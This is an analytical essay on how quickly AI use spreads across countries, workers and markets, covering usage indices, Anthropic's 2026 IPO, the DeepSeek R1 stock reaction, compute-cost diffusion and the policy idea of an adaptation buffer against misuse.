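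India fits this pattern well. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) puts income per person at $2,702 a year in India and about $90,000 in the United States, a ratio of 33. The 0.7 relationship predicts that Americans use Claude about 12 times as much per person as Indians (33^0.7 ≈ 12). In August 2025 the usage index was 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India, a ratio of 13.

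India ranks 101st of 116 countries in Claude use per working-age person. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, where most of India's technology industry is, account for over half of the country's use. Tasks from software-related occupations make up 45.2% of what people in India use Claude for. According to Anthropic, India's share of all Claude conversations fell from 7.2% in August 2025 to 5.8% in November.

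Claude use became more even across American states but less even across countries. The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* adds up every country's use per person and calculates how much of the total comes from the 20 countries where it is highest. Their share rose from 45% to 48% by February 2026. If use per person were equal in all 116 countries, the top 20 would have about 17%.

In January 2026 the Financial Times ran a headline about Anthropic's warning that richer countries' greater use of AI could deepen inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objected that the company's report didn't support the claim. The objection was fair at the time, since the report had found use "persistently uneven" across countries, which describes a large gap but not necessarily a growing one. The rise to 48% two months later is the first evidence in Anthropic's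 data that the gap is growing, but a 3-point difference between two samples is weak evidence of a trend.

### Why the two rankings disagree

Microsoft and Anthropic rank countries quite differently. The Claude figures below come from El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*, and the Microsoft figures are for the second quarter of 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Country | Working-age people using AI | Claude usage index, June 2026 |
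|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% | 5.81 |
| New Zealand | 43.0% (first quarter) | 4.84 |
| Australia | 39.5% (first quarter) | 6.40 |
| Switzerland | 37.8% (first quarter) | 5.02 |
| Costa Rica | 29.7% | 1.57 |
| Colombia | 25.9% | 1.18 |
| Dominican Republic | 25.8% | 0.67 |
| Mexico | 21.4% | 0.63 |
| Brazil | 20.2% | 0.96 |

Colombia and the Dominican Republic have almost the same share of AI users, but Colombians use Claude about 76% more per person. As with Texas and California, this is partly because Microsoft counts users while Anthropic counts conversations with its own product. A country whose programmers prefer another company's tools will therefore score low on Anthropic's index even if they use a lot of AI.

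People in richer and poorer countries also use AI for different things. Microsoft's analysis of conversations with its Copilot assistant found that requests for help with schoolwork were 32.3% more common in poorer countries than the world average, according to Blu Radio. People in richer countries asked more often about products to buy. If much of a country's growth in AI use comes from students using free chatbots, the country will rise in Microsoft's ranking without rising much in Anthropic's.

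Australia now leads the world in Claude use per person, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026). Israel, which led in August 2025 with an index of 7.0, has dropped out of the top five. Anthropic changed its sampling method in June, so these shifts may not reflect changes in how people behave.

### Europe and the United States

By Microsoft's count, people in western Europe are well ahead of Americans in using AI. But *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of American and European workers and found that the Americans were more likely to use AI in their jobs. Differences in the workers and in the kinds of firms they work for accounted for an important part of the gap. Use was also higher where employers encouraged it.

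Both findings could be true. Microsoft counts students and people who use AI only at home, while a survey about work leaves them out. A country can have many casual users and still do less with AI at work. That would also fit Anthropic's data, in which France's usage index is little more than half that of the United States.

But some of Microsoft's figures for Europe may be wrong. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks residents directly whether they used generative AI in the previous three months. In 2025 about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU said yes, including 48% in Denmark and 20% in Italy. Microsoft's estimates for the end of that year were almost the same for the two countries, at 28.7% for Denmark and 27.8% for Italy.

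Microsoft's method could miss many Danes. The keenest users there may prefer Macs, and if few Danes share their data, the estimate will be closer to the world average, which was then only 16.3%. Eurostat's figures have errors too, because people forget what they used or count things that aren't generative AI. Still, the two estimates for Denmark differ by 19 points, far more than the gap between most countries and the next one in Microsoft's ranking. If Microsoft's first-quarter estimate for the United States were 5 points too low, correcting it would move the country from 21st to about 17th.

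### When programmers in each country adopted AI

Programmers leave dated public records of their work, so their adoption of AI is easier to track. In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a model to tell functions written by AI from those written by people. They ran it on tens of millions of changes to Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work.

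By one estimate, AI was writing roughly 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. The estimated shares were a little under a quarter in Germany and France, about 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China.

The American share had been about 5% in 2022, so it grew by about one percentage point a month. At that rate, programmers in France and Germany were about half a year behind Americans, Indian programmers nine months, and Chinese programmers almost a year and a half. These lags are rough estimates because growth probably came in bursts after new models appeared. The classifier's errors can also differ by country, and it misses code that companies keep private.

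Indian programmers were only months behind American ones in adopting AI, even though the average Indian uses Claude about a thirteenth as much as the average American. In AI use, a programmer in Bengaluru has much more in common with an American programmer than with a farmer a few hours away.

More recent code data suggest that Japan was catching up. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reports that Japanese programmers uploaded 129% more code changes in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. But these figures also include code that people wrote themselves.

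### China

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer ChatGPT or Claude in China, so Anthropic's index shows little about AI use there. Chinese users use local chatbots such as DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao. Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI in the first half of 2025, according to Campus Technology.

China's own figure is more than twice as high. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37% of the population. That was up from 249 million six months earlier. Between the two counts, DeepSeek released R1, and its free chatbot became famous across the country.

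Neither figure is reliable. The Chinese survey includes children and relies on people to recognise what counts as generative AI, including AI inside other apps. Microsoft's estimate is probably too low, since ETN reported that the company expects China's figure to rise once it counts more AI services.

Uncertainty about the share of people using AI in China also affects the estimate for poorer countries as a whole, because China has over a fifth of their working-age population. If China's true share were 20 percentage points above Microsoft's estimate, the share for poorer countries would be more than 4 points higher. Their gap with richer countries in the second quarter of 2026 would be about 8 points instead of 12.6.

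The code data suggest that China was late, but the study ended in December 2024, a month before R1 was released, and many Chinese programmers use sites other than GitHub. According to the Chinese survey, the share of people using AI doubled in the next six months, so a lag measured at the end of 2024 was probably out of date by the following summer. This shows how quickly a large country can catch up once it has a good, free product in its own language.

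### Why people in some countries use AI less

Lack of internet access is the cause with the best evidence. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, and its report for the first quarter of 2026 compares the two groups of countries on these basics and on AI use. The last two rows of the table below divide the share of people using AI by the share with internet access and by the share with digital skills.

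| Share of people | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| With electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| With internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| With basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Using AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| AI users per 100 internet users | 30.5 | 23.4 |
| AI users per 100 people with digital skills | 39.2 | 32.0 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is 12.1 percentage points, but 7.1 among people with internet access. If the same share of people were online in poorer countries as in richer ones, and the new users took up AI as readily as existing ones, about 21% of people in poorer countries would use AI instead of 15.4%, which would close roughly half of the gap. That is probably too optimistic, since people still offline tend to be older and poorer than those already online.

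Microsoft uses data on devices and internet access to turn the AI use it observes on Windows computers into national estimates, so a country with few computers will have a low estimate partly because the method assumes low use. Surveying people in poorer countries directly would be a better test.

Richer countries tend to use AI more in both companies' data, and Microsoft found that the gap with richer countries widens sharply where output per person is below $20,000 a year. But income doesn't fully determine how much a country uses AI. According to VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á*, use in Vietnam reached 27.9% in the second quarter of 2026, almost the average for richer countries, while Malaysia had 22.6% and Thailand 13.4%. Malaysia and Thailand are both richer than Vietnam. Exame notes that use in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore is also well above what their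 incomes predict.

Schooling may explain some of Vietnam's lead. In the first three months of 2026, education accounted for 17% of the use of Google's Gemini in Vietnam, the highest share among six South-East Asian countries that Google studied.

Language could also matter, since people use a chatbot more if it understands them. Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written material for AI to learn from, have lower AI use even after adjusting for income and internet access. In Vietnam, by contrast, people write 89% of their requests to Gemini in Vietnamese.

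Microsoft also credits AI models' improved Korean and Japanese for recent growth in AI use in South Korea and Japan. On a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. South Korea's share rose by about 5 points in the second half of 2025, after GPT-5 came out.

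The timing only partly supports Microsoft's explanation. GPT-4o had closed more than half of the gap in Japanese by the summer of 2024, but use in Japan didn't grow quickly until 2025 to 2026. In between, in March 2025, OpenAI greatly improved ChatGPT's image generation. In its report for late 2025, Microsoft also credits government policy and features that appealed to South Korean consumers. Laos, one of Microsoft's examples of a language barrier, was among the seven countries where use grew fastest, rising 31% since the first half of 2025. Better models may have lowered the barrier there, or use may have grown quickly because it started from a small base.

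Free local or open-weight products seem to help AI spread where American companies do not sell theirs. AI use in Iran, Belarus and Russia, three of the countries where Microsoft found DeepSeek strongest, rose by 25% to 31% from the first half of 2025 to early 2026. DeepSeek also spread in Africa, partly through partnerships with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. But Microsoft has limited data for Russia and Iran, and ChatGPT is usually available too in the African countries where DeepSeek spread.

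Regulation is the least supported explanation for low use. Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands all apply the European Union's strict privacy rules, yet have shares above 40%. Italy, whose privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, trails these four countries, but by Microsoft's count so does Denmark, which had no such ban. Data rules could still slow the use of AI at work in banks or hospitals. That would reduce hours of use rather than the number of users, and might help explain why European workers trail American ones.

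The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also lists lack of awareness as a barrier to using AI in India outside the technology industry. Anthropic's logs can't show whether this is true, because they cover only people who already use Claude.

### Compared with older technologies

Countries used to adopt new technologies decades apart. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

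Comin and Hobijn separate two ways a country can be behind. If a technology arrives late, the country's whole adoption curve shifts to the right. If people use it less after it arrives, the curve is lower at every date. Researchers can distinguish the two from the shape of the curve over many years, but not from data for a single day.

For chatbots, the lag in arrival has almost disappeared. Anyone with an internet connection in a country where OpenAI offered ChatGPT could use it from the day it came out. Most of the remaining difference is in how many people use AI and how much they use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), a study of two centuries of data, Comin and Martí Mestieri found the same change in older technologies. The lag in arrival between rich and poor countries shrank over time, but the difference in how heavily people used a technology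 grew.

AI seems to be following that pattern. Poorer countries are perhaps two to three years behind richer ones in the share of people using AI. This lag isn't comparable with the 45-year one, which is the time from a technology's invention to a country's first adoption, because it measures the time between two groups reaching the same share of users. Differences in how much people use AI are already very large. Australians use Claude about 46 times as much per person as Haitians do, by El Observador's figures.

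AI spread fast because it runs on phones, computers and networks that people already had. The third of people in poorer countries who are still offline have to wait for that older technology before they can use AI.

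## What does being early bring to workers, firms, investors and countries?

A farmer in Malawi who first tries a chatbot two or three years after an engineer in San Francisco will start with a better and cheaper product than the engineer did. But by then the engineer may have gained skills, a job or company shares that the farmer will never get. There is less evidence on how much people gain by starting early than on how early they start.

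### Does practice make people better at using AI?

The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or 3 to 4 points higher after controlling for other factors. If practice caused the whole difference, a New Yorker who started six months after a San Franciscan would, for a while, have a few more unsuccessful conversations per hundred.

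Anthropic could observe only people who were still using Claude, which alone can create such a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 50%, and nobody improves. New users will average 60%. If two thirds of the weaker half quit within six months, the remaining users will average 65%. The five-point gap would look like an effect of experience, but it would come entirely from weaker users leaving.

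The two groups also wanted different things from Claude. Anthropic took its sample in the week of its Super Bowl adverts, which brought in many first-time users. Newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food, while long-standing users were more likely to ask for help with AI research, manuscripts and raising money for start-ups. Comparing people within the same narrow task removes much, but not all, of this problem. A banker and a student can both ask for a company valuation, but the banker will probably ask a better question. Six months of practice therefore probably brings at most three or four points.

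Following the same people over time is a better test. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked about 12,000 people who appeared to be new to Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Individuals barely changed. The share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%, while the average across all users rose about three times as much because later newcomers arrived with different habits. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals, and were present from the first conversations. Similarly, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that people who became long-term users were already writing more varied messages in their first five turns.

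Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that their measure of success is weak. Two people who checked a sample of conversations agreed only 62% of the time on whether the task had been completed, and the software that labelled the rest often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had only said something like "Hi". Between half and two thirds of Copilot use was also looking up facts, which people have little room to get better at compared with running several coding agents in 2026.

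*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied people who do that kind of work. It followed the same employees over time and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. But the tools were also improving, so it's unclear how much of the rise in output came from practice.

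Even where skill with AI matters, late starters may be able to acquire it quickly. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a chatbot. The chatbot helped on average, but the gains went mostly to people who were good at getting useful answers out of it and checking them. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained, and people with poor chatbot skills gained little or did worse. Results were more equal when participants also received maps of the concepts. By writing down a good way of working, an employer in New York might therefore give its staff much of what early users learned. Some of the early users' skill will also go out of date, as tricks for prompting 2024 chatbots did when models improved.

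The evidence on pay is mixed. A University of Oxford study of more than 10 million British job adverts found that advertised salaries were on average 23% higher for candidates with AI skills, according to the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026). In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Another version of the research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for early adopters and the most intensive users.

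Both findings could be right, since many adverts that ask for AI skills are for people who build AI systems, while the Danish study covers ordinary users such as accountants and teachers. Some Danish workers who took up chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change the average. So far, the labour market has rewarded scarce technical skills much more clearly than early use of chatbots. The Danish records end before coding agents became common, so they can't show what early use of agents is worth.

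### Can a lab profit from a lead of a few months?

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have yet to receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so investors paid around 22 times annual revenue.

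Open-weight models were only four to six months behind. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $34 billion in six months, which would be about 2% of the company's value even if all of it were profit. So investors must have been paying for a long series of leads, much higher sales, or some advantage that lasts after a competitor's model has caught up, rather than for the current lead.

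The argument for the series of leads is that customers pay a lot for the newest model. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September, after allowing for those who cut back or left.

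The 80% figure also shows that the revenue is fragile. Customers mostly move from one Anthropic model to the next, so if a company stopped releasing better models, most of its sales might be exposed to cheaper competitors within about half a year.

Prices are falling about as quickly as followers catch up. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of ability fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, which means it halved roughly every four months. In July OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, called the risk of businesses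 switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

Vercel runs a service that sends developers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026 open models processed more than half of the text on the service, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money. On average, customers therefore paid Anthropic at least about twice as much for each piece of text as they paid other providers. They seem to have moved routine work to cheap models and kept the hardest work with Anthropic, the leader. If so, followers can take most of the volume without taking most of the revenue, at least while hard work keeps growing.

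A lab may also keep customers through the software around the model. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, told a San Francisco industry summit that customers switch models easily but tend to stay with the tools developers work in, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Newcomer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, similarly puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months but expects switching to stay difficult for longer, because companies build Claude Code into their systems for testing and releasing software. Neither view is entirely disinterested. Databricks, for instance, sells a router that sends simple questions to cheaper models, so it gains if customers stop caring which model they use.

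Competitors even pay the leaders for help catching up. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and says they probably included labs training models on Claude's answers. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months.

Whether Anthropic turns its high revenue into profit will depend on its costs. Computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, nearly all on computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter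 pace.

A lead of a few months is very valuable to a lab that can keep renewing it, but worth little otherwise. Anthropic has to keep paying for computers whether or not its next model is the best. A follower with an open-weight model can get by with a later release, because its customers expect to pay less.

### Does New York price the news late?

If San Franciscans understand AI months before New Yorkers, some of them should be able to profit from the New York stock market. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model is a famous test. DeepSeek published the model and its method on Monday 20 January 2025, when American markets were closed for a holiday. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, crashed a week later.

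| Date in 2025 | Event | Nvidia's closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Last trading day before R1 | $138 |
| 21 January | First trading day after R1 | $141 |
| 23 January | | $147 |
| 24 January | | $143 |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app tops Apple's American download chart | $118 |
| 28 January | | $129 |

For four trading days after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia traded above its pre-release price. It then fell 17% in one day, losing almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Someone who read DeepSeek's paper on the Monday of the release and bet against Nvidia at the next day's close would have made about 16% within four trading days. The market's delay looks even longer if counted from December 2024, when DeepSeek published the low training cost of V3, the model R1 was built on.

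But the market may have been wrong on 27 January, rather than slow to react in the days before. Investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. Many AI researchers expected the opposite, because cheaper AI gets used more and R1 produced long answers that took a lot of computation. Nvidia regained more than a third of the loss the next day and in July 2025 became the first company worth $4 trillion. If so, the best-informed people would have ignored R1 or bought Nvidia that Monday, and an engineer who bet against Nvidia would have misjudged the news despite hearing it early.

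The prices don't show who was early. R1's paper was free to read in New York and San Francisco at the same time, and the app's popularity over the weekend probably made many investors pay attention at once. To find a lag between the cities, a researcher would need dated trades by funds in each.

Some investors claim an edge over New York. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that his investment firm would have much more situational awareness than the people who manage money there. The Wall Street Journal reported that his fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, when the American stock market returned about 6%. The result is impressive, but AI shares are volatile and half a year is short, so a fund without special knowledge could have matched it by betting heavily on the right companies. Aschenbrenner had also made the argument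 behind his bet public.

The clearest examples of early knowledge in 2026 involved facts known inside one company. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that in October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an event for investors. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 145% to 45%. Anthropic's managers must have known about the slowdown earlier, but securities law generally forbids insiders to trade on such facts.

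Anthropic's first day on the stock market rewarded investors who had bought before trading began. Shares offered at $83 closed at just over $97, a 17% gain, on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost about 13% by the close. The largest gains went to much earlier backers. Amazon, based in Seattle, held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

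San Francisco's insiders have a mixed record as forecasters. Guests at the summit where Ghodsi spoke were almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's debut, which went well. A year earlier, guests at the same event had picked Perplexity, an AI search firm, as the company they would most like to bet against. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told this year's audience that they had lost money on that view. Srinivas has an interest in saying so, but the company had survived and rebuilt itself around business customers.

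### What has San Francisco gained?

In an April 2026 article reprinted by Hindustan Times, the Economist found surprisingly few rewards of being early to AI in San Francisco, which hosts the two leading labs. After inflation, the average home in the city was worth 15% less than at its 2022 peak, compared with 4% less across the country. In SoMa, a district near the financial centre, prices had fallen by almost 40%. Nearly 35% of offices were vacant, and the metropolitan area's labour force had shrunk by 1% in a year. Prices had risen by close to 10% in the five most expensive postcodes, but they had risen at least as fast in Aspen and parts of the Hamptons, so the stock market was a likelier cause than AI.

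The Economist's explanation was that the rest of the city's technology industry, which is much larger than the AI labs, was shrinking. Employment in computer systems design had fallen 13% since 2022. Some firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, others had left the city to save money, and AI threatened programmers' jobs. AI labs also employ few people for their revenue. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so most of its revenue growth didn't require new staff.

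By October the housing market looked very different. The Irish Times' *‘Nobody ate, nobody drank’*, a letter from the city, reported that rents had risen 22% in 12 months, to more than $4,500 a month for a one-bedroom flat. Rents may have jumped after the Economist's article, or the measures may differ, since the Economist adjusted for inflation. The letter also describes young AI workers offering shares as deposits on houses. It is good evidence that AI money had reached landlords, but much weaker evidence about offices, shops or jobs.

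Higher rents also offset part of what a newcomer gains. A 22% rise to $4,500 adds about $810 a month, or nearly $10,000 a year. An engineer who moves from New York for the know-how needs to earn that much more after tax than a year earlier to be as well off. The surest gains go to people who owned property in the city before the boom, whether or not they use AI.

More of the money may arrive in 2027. Anthropic's employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, but most holders have to wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May. How much they spend locally after that and how many of them stay in the city will be a better test of the boom than anything that happened in April.

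### Do countries gain more from inventing AI or from using it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country's power depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology than on inventing it a few years early. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, are ones that many industries can use. They raise a country's productivity only when ordinary firms across the economy adopt them, which has usually taken decades.

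Ding's main evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to American success in spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry but, contrary to many people's expectations, did not overtake the United States. Ding argues that American firms used computers more widely because America had trained more software engineers.

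On this theory, China's lag of four to six months behind the best American models should hardly matter. The number of Chinese factories and hospitals with engineers who can fit a model into their work should matter much more. The same reasoning makes the United States look weaker, because it ranks 21st in Microsoft's count of AI users. It may do better on productive use by firms, which is what interests Ding.

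Falling prices support Ding's argument. If the price of a given level of AI halves every four months, a country that invented nothing can buy last year's best AI for about an eighth of what early customers paid. Most of the benefit then goes to whoever uses AI well. The Danish evidence also fits, since reorganising work takes longer than getting access to AI. Most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had introduced chatbots within two years, and workers had new tasks, but neither earnings nor hours had changed.

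The main objection is that, unlike electricity, AI now helps to build better AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company selling shares has reason to call its plan essential, but METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes the idea of AI improving AI hard to dismiss.

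A hypothetical example shows how such a loop could favour the inventor. Suppose a leading country's AI doubles in ability in 12 months, then in six, then in three, because each generation speeds up work on the next. A second country follows the same path six months behind.

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
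| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |

If a country's speed of progress depends only on how good its AI already is, the follower passes through every stage at the same speed as the leader did, just later. This feedback loop alone doesn't lengthen the lag, but the leader's advantage still doubles in nine months. Each month of lag therefore matters more, and a six-month lead that would hardly matter in the history of electricity might be enough to win most of a market.

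In practice, followers' paths differ. A shortage of chips would lengthen the lag, as would a leader keeping its best models for its own researchers, while distillation and published papers would shorten it.

Ding's argument would still apply to everything outside AI research. A model eight times better at designing models doesn't by itself reorganise a hospital or retrain a factory's staff, and the country that built it has to do that work just as other countries do. The exception would be AI that could also do much of that work itself, by connecting to a firm's old software, rewriting its procedures and teaching its employees. Such AI would shorten the decades that adoption took in Ding's history, but for every country allowed to buy it.

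## What does the speed of diffusion change for governments and for safety?

The falling prices that let a farmer in Malawi use last year's best AI will also let a criminal use it. Governments worry most about a few abilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping a novice make a dangerous virus. The faster these abilities spread from the lab that first develops them, the less time governments have to prepare.

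### Why cheaper training helps both leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the spread with a simple model. Money buys computing power, and computing power buys performance:

performance = A(H(money spent on training))

Here H is calculations per dollar, which rises as chips improve, and A is performance per calculation, which rises as algorithms improve. For machine-learning chips, calculations per dollar have doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the calculations needed for a given result every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year (2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6).

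Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. In a ChinaTalk interview after DeepSeek released R1, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that the cost for language models falls by a factor of roughly four a year.

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leader, gets better performance for the same money. As an invented example, suppose a lab spends $100 million to become the first with some new ability, a company has $10 million for training, and a small group has $400,000. Their budgets stay fixed, and costs fall fourfold each year.

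| Years since the lab got the ability | Cost of training a model with it | Who can afford it | What the lab's $100 million now buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | The lab | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | The lab | $400 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | The lab and the company | $1.6 billion |
| 4 | $390,000 | Everyone | $25.6 billion |

After four years everyone has the ability, but the leading lab is as far ahead as before. In practice, leaders have also raised their training budgets, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to reportedly as much as $100 million for GPT-4. The leader's advantage shrinks only where extra performance stops being useful, as happened with reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

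Dangerous AI abilities will usually appear first at a few rich companies, which regulators can monitor, and will later reach people whom regulators can't monitor.

The table assumes that everyone has to train their own model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the small group can download them instead of training a model, and nobody can take the weights back. The group's wait is then the lag of the best open-weight models, which was about four to six months for general ability in the summer of 2026.

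### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this wait an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Toner suggests helping power and water companies overhaul their security, building the newest models into defensive software, and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that restricting who has AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks good uses.

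The length of the buffer can matter a great deal. Suppose a new model can break into software that 10,000 hospitals use. The lab and the software's makers need three months to find the flaws and write the fixes, and after that a fifth of the remaining unprotected hospitals install them each month. These numbers are invented too. When attackers get an open-weight model with the same ability, the number of hospitals still exposed is:

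exposed hospitals = 10,000 × 0.8^(months of warning − 3)

| Months of warning | Months spent installing fixes | Hospitals still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 3 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 7 | About 2,100 |

With a four-month lag, the hospitals have barely started when the attacks become possible. With a ten-month lag, nearly four in five are safe.

The warning period starts when defenders find out, which may be long after the lab does. If the lab used the model privately for two months without telling anyone, a six-month buffer would shrink to four months for everyone else. An early warning would protect almost 2,900 more hospitals without slowing any developer.

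A buffer can also end early if, as Toner points out, someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In biology, a six-month buffer may help little because a vaccine takes longer and attackers may have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

Toner limits the argument to misuse. If a lab loses control of its own model, this happens at the frontier, possibly before outsiders know the model exists, so there is no buffer.

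### What does a six-week delay buy?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

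The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

One training run will start six weeks late, but the forecasters expect AI to become dangerous only two to three days later as a result. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, since its staff can improve algorithms, collect data and run the later stages of training on models they already have.

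Better algorithms alone recover part of the time lost to a late start. If they halve every eight months the computing power needed for a run, one that starts six weeks late needs about 11% less. A hypothetical 90-day run would then take about 80 days, recovering about 10 of the 42 days lost. Later runs may recover more.

Amodei was comparing the six weeks with his competitors' lag. If Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind in July, six weeks is almost a third of that lead. The delay can therefore matter a lot to Anthropic while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

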